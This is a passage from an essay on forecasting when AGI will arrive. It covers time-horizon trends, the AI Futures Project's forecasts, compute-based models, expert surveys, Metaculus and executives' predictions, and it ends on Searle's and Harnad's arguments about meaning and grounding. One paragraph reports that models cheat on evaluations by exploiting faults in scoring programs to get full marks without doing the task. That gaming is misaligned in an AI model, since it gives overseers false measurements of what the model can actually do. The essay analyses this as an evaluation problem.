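Mistakes in the human timings affect the projected date fairly little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about five months if the doubling time is four months. The doubling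 time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

Four months is probably a better estimate of the time horizon's doubling time than 89 days. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how much harder tasks get for an AI as they take humans longer, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models were still in the easier range in 2024, which probably makes growth since then look faster than it was. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both past that range, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months.

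Neither column gives a date for AGI. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human testers knew little about the projects, so their times are closer to those of a new freelancer than of an experienced employee. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and an automatic score, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade.

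The forecaster therefore has to add time for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends outside software, in areas such as self-driving and general computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

A shorter horizon in other kinds of work can mean a long delay. If the horizon for some office work is a hundredth of the software horizon and also doubles every four months, it will reach any given length 27 months later. A forecast of May 2027 for software then becomes August 2029 for that work. If the horizon is a thousandth as long, the date is September 2030. Forecasters have good data on the growth of the software horizon but very little on this delay, although the delay may add more years to the final forecast than that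 growth does.

### From automated coding to AGI

By contrast, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, first estimates when AI will take over programming at AI companies. Its researchers then model how much faster those companies would develop AI that can do everything else.

Their first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better methods. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. The researchers choose the time horizon an automated coder would need, estimate how much effective compute would produce it, and project when companies will have that much. In the model, effective compute grows faster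 once AI begins to help with research, which produces better AI that can help more.

The required time horizon is a matter of opinion. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of it from three years to one year, at 80 percent success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He and Eli Lifland also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

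By August the group thought this method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume uplift minus one grows exponentially. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling of uplift minus one makes them twice as fast, and the next three times as fast.

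The group's forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR reported on a study inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered in Infobae's news article *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it.

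Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast, enough to fit a year's progress into seven months. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 percent.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
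| Automated coder | Replace a company's human software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace even a team of the world's best human AI researchers | Probably during 2027 (November) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 (November) |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also make the April date for the automated coder obsolete, since an AI company that no longer needs human researchers would not need human programmers either.

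Top-expert-dominating AI is the closest of the three to AGI. The expert panel with a median of 2050 used a lower standard, comparing AI with professionals at the 90th percentile. The difference in standards therefore cannot explain why the AI Futures Project expects top-expert-dominating AI so much sooner.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. The runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February 2027.

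These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data or METR's report. Some of the data is also poor. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence about the company as a whole. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

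The group was too optimistic about the speed of progress in 2025 and too cautious in August 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had improved at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The November figure for AI-driven acceleration then put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

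In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expects faster progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. That seems a better reading of the evidence, because one uncertain estimate of acceleration is a weak basis for such a large revision, especially when most of the support for that estimate is hidden.

### Two earlier forecasts based on computation

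Before METR introduced time horizons, forecasters mostly extrapolated trends in computation. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody would be able to afford it.

Her estimates came from biology. Her "lifetime" anchor was about 10^24 operations, the number a brain would perform in a billion seconds, or 32 years, if it performed about 10^15 a second. At the other extreme, she estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 operations. Her other anchors used the size of the human brain or genome to estimate the size of neural network and amount of training needed. She weighted the anchors, allowed for cheaper chips, better methods and larger budgets, and arrived at a median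 of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The two extremes are 17 powers of ten apart. If the computation that a company could afford grew tenfold every two years, switching from one to the other would move the date by 34 years. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the weights Cotra chose. Developers have since trained models with more than 10^24 operations without producing transformative AI, so the bare lifetime figure was too low, though she had given that anchor little weight.

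Cotra's broader emphasis on computation has held up better than the dates she forecast. She now works at METR, and in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) she thinks that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. She presents this as conditional on the acceleration compounding, and does not rely on biological anchors.

In 2023, the research organisation Epoch AI proposed another threshold in *The Direct Approach*. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu asked how much computation would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's over the length of an important piece of work, such as a scientific paper. They argued that a model that could do this could probably do that work.

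The calculation uses scaling laws. A model's excess loss, the amount above the floor, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about 4.6 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 99, to be 99 percent sure. If each token supplies 0.05 units, that takes about 92 tokens. For the judge to stay less sure than that through a 10,000-token paper, the excess loss would have to fall to about 0.0005. The scaling law then gives the computation needed to reach that loss. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted the result because human judges are far from ideal, and regarded it as a rough upper limit on the requirement, since a model might do useful science without writing exactly like a scientist.

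Nobody has trained a model large enough to test that limit, but recent progress has mostly come from something other than lower pre-training loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training losses of its models. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over a shorter period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to more than three and a half hours. Changes in how the software splits text may distort OpenAI's comparison, and pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3. Still, the Direct Approach relies on pre-training loss, which hardly changed while the models became much more capable.

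None of these methods has a record of correct AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated its methods are.

### Where extrapolation goes wrong

Time horizon estimates are least reliable for the models with the longest ones, which are where forecasts start. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops, so a handful of results can change the estimate greatly.

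Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. A model may, for example, exploit a fault in the scoring program to get full marks without doing the task. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR did not consider the estimates robust. Forecasters who use such a result should therefore quote both figures. A very large difference between them suggests that the test no longer measures the model well.

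A straight line on the chart may also suggest more regularity than there is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Fithian's flat stretch is an example. The trend can still help predict the next measurement, but its shape does not show whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

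Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four figures gives a 50 percent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both horizons are far below the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached on METR's tasks in February, but the increase implies a doubling about every five months.

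Progress looks slower at higher reliability. The same rough fit gives an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, but this extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Similarly, Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 percent success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, and that the gap is growing. His comparison is a strong reason to doubt the earliest dates for replacing workers, because workers have to be reliable. It is weaker evidence against progress itself, since OpenAI's success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months.

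The fast growth may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answer. METR's November tests included work that needs more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

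Finally, a chart with dates along the bottom does not show how much companies spend to keep the line rising. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. The largest run would then cost $81 billion after four years and $729 billion after six. Revenue could pay for some of this, but no company can triple its spending indefinitely.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that companies could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. They expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest constraints. The shortage of human-written text may matter less for models that learn by reinforcement, but these models need long tasks with reliable scores, which are expensive to make.

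Reinforcement learning may have produced a temporary spurt. While it used only a small part of a company's computation, the company could increase that part tenfold without increasing the total by much. Once it uses a large part, that part can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles from the published report.

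These limits matter much more for distant dates than for near ones. Two more doublings will probably happen before money or electricity runs short. If the horizon for some kind of work is a thousandth of the horizon for software, the ten extra doublings take 40 months at the present pace and 80 months at half that pace.

### What the models assume about meaning

None of these models includes a variable for meaning or understanding, so each would predict the same date for two systems that did the same work equally well, even if only one understood it. METR counts completed tasks, Cotra counted computing operations, and Barnett and Besiroglu asked whether a judge could tell a model's text from a person's. Even "research taste" in the AI Futures Project's model is a level of performance.

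That is reasonable under a behavioural definition of AGI. But forecasters also assume that performance will keep rising on work that nobody has yet measured, and they could be wrong about this if the objection from meaning is right. If some work requires an understanding that language models cannot acquire, the models' time horizons for that work should stop growing even if the software trend continues.

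The weak results on judgement in November are compatible with that prediction, but they are also what one would expect if developers lack a good way to reward judgement during training. Once developers find one, models should improve at such work if the problem was training, but remain poor at it if the problem is a lack of understanding.

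## Reading surveys, forecasting platforms and executives' predictions

The main reason to ask people when AGI will arrive is that they can take into account things that trend lines don't include, such as doubts that language models understand anything. But a published year rarely shows what the person took into account, so a reader needs to know who answered, what they were asked, when they answered and how their earlier predictions turned out.

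### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, which was everyone it could find contact details for. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that the replies would not come mainly from people worried about AI.

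| Answers given | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed the people they had invited by mistake. The article gives 2059 for the 2022 round, but the 13-year change that Grace and colleagues reported between 2022 and 2023 implies 2060.

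The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. It fell fastest between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

These dates may not match any respondent's answer. Some respondents give the year by which they think HLMI has a set chance of arriving, and others give the chance that it will arrive by a set year. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then average across individuals, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes for the first round. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90, 60 and 0 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the published date for a 50 percent chance would be 2042, although two of the three think HLMI will probably have arrived by then and the other is sure it will not. An analysis by AI Impacts found that using the median instead would change the combined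 forecast considerably. Its author had very little confidence that this would be an improvement, but was much more confident that charts should show how widely the answers vary.

Small changes in the question also change the answers. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an example from a 2016 survey about sorting images into classes. Researchers asked for the year with an even chance of success said 2020. Those asked for the chance of success by 2026 said 50 percent, which puts the even chance six years later. Many respondents had probably never thought about such a date before the survey.

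Non-response has only a small effect on the survey's date. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023 and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average and expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. The survey has a bigger gap at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Portfolio reports that these companies' staff are probably under-represented. If the staff agree with their executives, their under-representation also makes the published date too late.

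A more serious weakness is that the answers are old. The 2042 date reflects what researchers thought in December 2024, before METR had published its first time horizons. The same survey's estimate moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so it is risky to quote 2042 as current opinion.

### Turning the expert panel's 2050 into a probability

The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel choose its members. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events, answer the same questions.

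The panel's median of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert, surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026, put the chance of such agreement at 80 percent. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also put the chance of agreement at 80 percent, and their median year for AGI was 2047.

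To remove the condition, multiply each chance by 0.8.

| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the 50 percent given for 2050 and the 75 percent given for 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. Saying that these experts give even odds of AGI by 2050 is therefore about seven years too early.

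The figure of 2057 is approximate, mainly because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance of it by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50, 20 and 90 percent respectively. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, as on the real panel, and multiplying them gives 40 percent. But the three experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30, 16 and about 86 percent, so the median is 30 percent. If their answers to the second question were instead 20, 90 and 50 percent, the median would be about 48 percent. Telling which case is closer to the truth would require the individual answers. The straight line between 2050 and 2065 is also approximate, but a reasonable curve would probably move the result by only a year or so.

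The question is also partly about agreement among the panellists, who could recognise AGI late or disagree about whether a system meets the definition. The format of a survey can also greatly change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post critical of the panel, cites an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent, while those who answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave 1 in 15 million. An effect that large is much less likely for a chance near 50 percent, but the example is a good reason not to treat 2050 and 2047 as meaningfully different.

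The panel's date of 2057 is 15 years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI. Different definitions cannot explain the gap, because HLMI includes physical tasks and has a stricter limit on cost, making it the harder target in most respects. The panel also answered 16 months later, after rapid progress, which makes its later date more surprising. The choice of experts probably accounts for some of the gap. The panel was also asked separately whether AGI will come at all, which may have contributed by prompting people to consider that it may not.

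The organisers also asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers could show how much experts worry about meaning and thought, but the published highlights leave them out. The 2050 date alone is therefore not evidence of whether experts consider grounding, world models or continual learning (the ability to go on learning after training) an obstacle. One person may say 2050 because language models lack a world model, and another because she expects investors to lose patience. In an earlier wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panellists' written explanations revealed deep disagreements even where their forecasts pointed the same way.

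### Metaculus in both directions

Thousands of volunteers on Metaculus can revise their forecasts at any time, so its dates stay current longer than a survey's. The forecast for its harder question, the one with the model car, has changed the most. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that this forecast fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five.

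The median wait then rose from about six years in February 2025 to seven in February 2026, when forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than those forecast a year before. During the same year, the leading models' time horizons more than quadrupled.

The model car requirement may explain this rise. A forecaster can be impressed by programming agents and still choose a later date for this question because robots have been disappointing, so the rise need not mean that the automation of office work is further off. 80,000 Hours also points out that the question does not test whether a system can carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

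People who choose to forecast AI also tend to be unusually interested in it, which probably makes their predicted dates earlier. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI gave a 25 percent chance that AGI, defined roughly as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28 percent chance by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference. It is hard to tell whether the rest is because studying AI makes people expect AGI sooner or because people who expect it soon decide to study it.

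Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, forecasting platforms and computational models all show it. This agreement is some evidence, but much weaker than if the forecasters had reached it separately, because they all used ChatGPT in the same winter and many of them read one another's work.

### What researchers think about scaling

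The surveys so far asked when AGI would come. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked the research community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. The survey was for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), and 475 people took part, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

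Sceptics often quote this result, and it is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling would be enough. It is poor evidence for any date, because the question did not mention one and a researcher who answered "very unlikely" might, like LeCun, expect a better method fairly soon. "Current AI approaches" is also vague, since people could disagree about whether it includes the later growth of reinforcement learning and agents. The result also does not show what researchers thought was missing, which could as easily have been memory or reliability as understanding.

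A smaller poll suggests that many researchers do separate the need for new ideas from the date. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives these results:

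| Is a breakthrough necessary? | Share | When will AGI arrive? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, a fundamental one | 52.4% | It already exists | 22.3% |
| Current methods may be enough | 26.2% | Within two years | 24.3% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% | In three to five years | 19.4% |
| | | Never | 3.9% |

Of the respondents, 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4 percent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 percent, or 19 people, must therefore have held both views. They thought something essential was missing, or had been until recently, but did not expect a long wait.

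A majority in both surveys doubted that present methods were enough, even after a year and a half of rapid progress. The difference between 76 and 52 percent doesn't show that doubt about scaling fell, because the questions differ, the Cybernews sample is small, and the people who reply to a technology publication may be unlike those who reply to a scientific society.

### Executives and critics

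The people who run AI companies give the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues say that leaders at the most advanced laboratories forecast AGI in one to four years. These leaders see models before anyone else does, but they need investors and customers. Prominent sceptics have interests too, as the table shows.

| Speaker | Statement | What would arrive | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026: 2028 or 2029 | Human-level AI | Heads Google DeepMind |
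| Dario Amodei | October 2024: possibly as early as 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Heads Anthropic |
| Greg Brockman | September 2026: perhaps now | AGI | President of OpenAI |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025: about ten years | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as people | Co-founded OpenAI, later started an AI education company |
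| Yann LeCun | 2024: several years, if not a decade | Human-level AI | Worked at Meta, later started a company that builds world models |

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports how Hassabis's forecast for AGI has changed. In December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he said around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. The middle of his range moved about four and a half years earlier in ten months. He has grown more confident partly because of progress in AI agents. He has also acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He may still be sincere about the date, but readers have reason to give more weight to what he says is still missing, because admitting gaps in his own company's products doesn't make AGI seem more urgent.

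In April Hassabis listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as areas where models need to improve. He did not list grounding as a separate problem. Karpathy, explaining his forecast to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also complained that models cannot learn continually. Yet Hassabis's date is six or seven years earlier than Karpathy's. They seem to disagree mostly about how long engineers will need to correct similar faults.

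Amodei's statement is hard to score because "as early as 2026" gives only the earliest date he considered plausible, so he could be right even if powerful AI arrives in 2035. His interests also go beyond selling software. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that in September 2026 he called for slower development and independent evaluation of models. A belief that AGI is close helps a company raise money, but it is also the main reason to ask the industry to slow down. The same account dates Brockman's remark about AGI to the week OpenAI released Astra, when the company's president had the most to gain from making it.

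LeCun's date is long before the expert panel's 2057, even though he expects human-level AI to come from something other than language models. His company's success depends on his being right about that, while OpenAI's depends on language models reaching that level.

Interests cannot explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often predict very different dates.

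### Who has been right so far

AI researchers looked like excellent forecasters for about six years. In the 2016 survey, they predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander graded those predictions in 2023 and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Their median year for the history essay was 2023, which was right. They had also given a range of dates for each milestone that they were 90 percent sure of, and only one result fell outside its range. They had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not.

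Nine milestones arrived earlier than researchers expected in the 2022 survey, and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened when the survey was taken, including a poker program's 2019 victory over leading professionals, which the researchers predicted for 2027. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected tasks to be achieved also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

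Alexander suspects that many people give a number of years that sounds sensible for a problem of a given difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. He calls this Platt's law, after Charles Platt's remark that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date should have stayed roughly the same if respondents had been predicting fixed events, or moved six years later if they had only been repeating the same number of years. It moved three years later. The success of the 2016 survey may therefore be partly due to luck, because people who habitually say "about seven years" will be right if someone happens to ask them seven years beforehand.

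The forecasters' performance on the milestones is also a reason to be careful with the AI Impacts dates for HLMI. The date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, and it now looks more like a guess that nobody had reason to revise until ChatGPT appeared than a stable, well-informed opinion.

The expert panel also underestimated progress, at least on METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026 the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which was the old trend. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts expected even slower progress over the longer term. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Eight hours is only 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours,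 so the experts' date implies at least 18 months per doubling.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader's estimate should therefore be somewhat earlier than 2057, but not by the full size of the error on METR's chart. An expert can be wrong about software tasks with automatic scoring and still be right that a 90th-percentile lawyer or manager will be much harder to match.

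People who expect AGI soon have been better at forecasting near-term benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose respondents were mostly early in their AI careers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. That counts in their favour, but predicting a test score a year ahead doesn't involve any of the hard steps from there to AGI.

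Metaculus has a longer record. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the platform, 56 of them about AI. Its forecasts easily beat a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before, but their advantage was smaller on the AI questions, 0.88 points compared with 1.25 for all questions. Most Metaculus questions concern events a month or a year away, so skill at answering them may not carry over to something as distant and unfamiliar as AGI.

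Executives have usually predicted the direction of AI progress correctly but expected it too soon. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within two years. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, but by that September this was not true at most companies. 80,000 Hours considers company leaders the group that has been most right about recent progress, despite their optimism, and guesses that AGI may come only a few years later than they say. Adding three to five years to Hassabis's forecast gives a date between 2031 and 2034. That range includes the Metaculus date of 2033 and is more than two decades earlier than the panel's date of 2057.

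## Judging the argument that meaning needs grounding

The published survey results do not show how much weight experts give to doubts about meaning, so readers have to judge the arguments behind those doubts directly. Many of these arguments go back to a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

### The Chinese room

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room full of rulebooks. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out whatever characters the rules prescribe, and passes back answers so good that everyone outside assumes a Chinese speaker wrote them. Set out in steps, the argument is:

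1. A person could carry out by hand any program that answers questions in Chinese.
2. Doing so would not make that person understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person, who is only one part of it, does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebooks, so that the whole system was inside one head, and would still understand no Chinese. His answer relies on an intuition about a feat nobody could perform. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than 10^11 parameters, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each of them. At one multiplication a second, a person would need over 3,000 years per token. It is hard to be confident about what someone who could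 do this in their head would understand.

More important for a forecaster, Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. His argument is about whether giving such answers amounts to understanding, and it gives no reason to expect a program to perform badly.

Other critics suggested connecting the program to a robot with cameras and arms. Searle thought the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. Harnad disagrees in *Language writ large* (2025). He argues that a person can take the computer's place because a program is the same whatever machine runs it. Sensing and moving are different, because nobody could become the robot just by following its program. Harnad concludes that the room shows conversation is not enough for understanding, but doesn't rule out understanding in a robot.

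### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's. He asks whether a system's symbols are about anything, regardless of what the system understands. His learner, who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, can go from one unknown word to another forever. The difficulty affects words that stand for things, such as "milk", "pour" and "sour". A word such as "if" doesn't stand for anything, and a learner can learn the rules for using it from text.

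Harnad and his colleagues have measured how big the gap is in an ordinary dictionary. They treat the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. Suppose it defines "milk" as "the white drink that cows give" and "cow" as "an animal kept for its milk". These definitions lead someone who knows neither word in a circle, but someone who has seen and tasted milk can work out roughly what a cow is. They looked for the smallest set of words a reader must already know to learn all the rest from definitions. In the network, this is the smallest set whose removal breaks every circle.

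The smallest set of words from which all the others in a dictionary can be defined contains only about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, and all of them lie within a core of about a tenth of the dictionary. Harnad bets that the number would be about the same for everything a language model has read, although he thinks children need far more experience than this minimum.

A text-only model has not learned even one of these words from experience, which leads to Harnad's argument:

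1. A word is about something, for a given system, only if the system has learned to recognise that thing by sensing and acting, or has learned the word from others that it connected to things in this way.
2. Definitions have to end somewhere, so some words need the direct connection.
3. A text-only model neither senses nor acts.
4. None of its words is about anything for the model itself, however much it has read.

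Harnad compares the model to a dictionary, whose words depend on the experience of the people who wrote it. A reader who knows what milk is can learn from the model what kefir is. The model gains nothing from its own explanation, because it has not connected any of the words to things in the world. Harnad insists that the model has no grounding at all.

Harnad also admits that he did not expect models to perform so well without grounding, and he offers six "hunches" about why they do. The text comes from people whose words are grounded, so it carries traces of their experience. Definitions are circular, so a small core of words can be used to define all the others. Producing language and comprehending it mirror each other. Across an enormous body of text, statements may come to resemble the structure of what they describe, even though single words do not. Neural networks may sort things into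 categories much as people do, exaggerating the differences between categories and shrinking those within them. Finally, he mentions a conjecture by the linguist Noam Chomsky about the laws of thought.

Harnad has not tested whether these ideas explain what models can do. But each idea describes how text can make up for missing experience, so the better they explain those abilities, the less reason there is to expect an ungrounded model to fail in conversation.

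### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, go further than Searle and Harnad by predicting that something will go wrong. NLU stands for natural language understanding. They begin with a definition. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation M between forms and communicative intents, the things people use those forms to convey or bring about. In set notation,

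M ⊆ E × I

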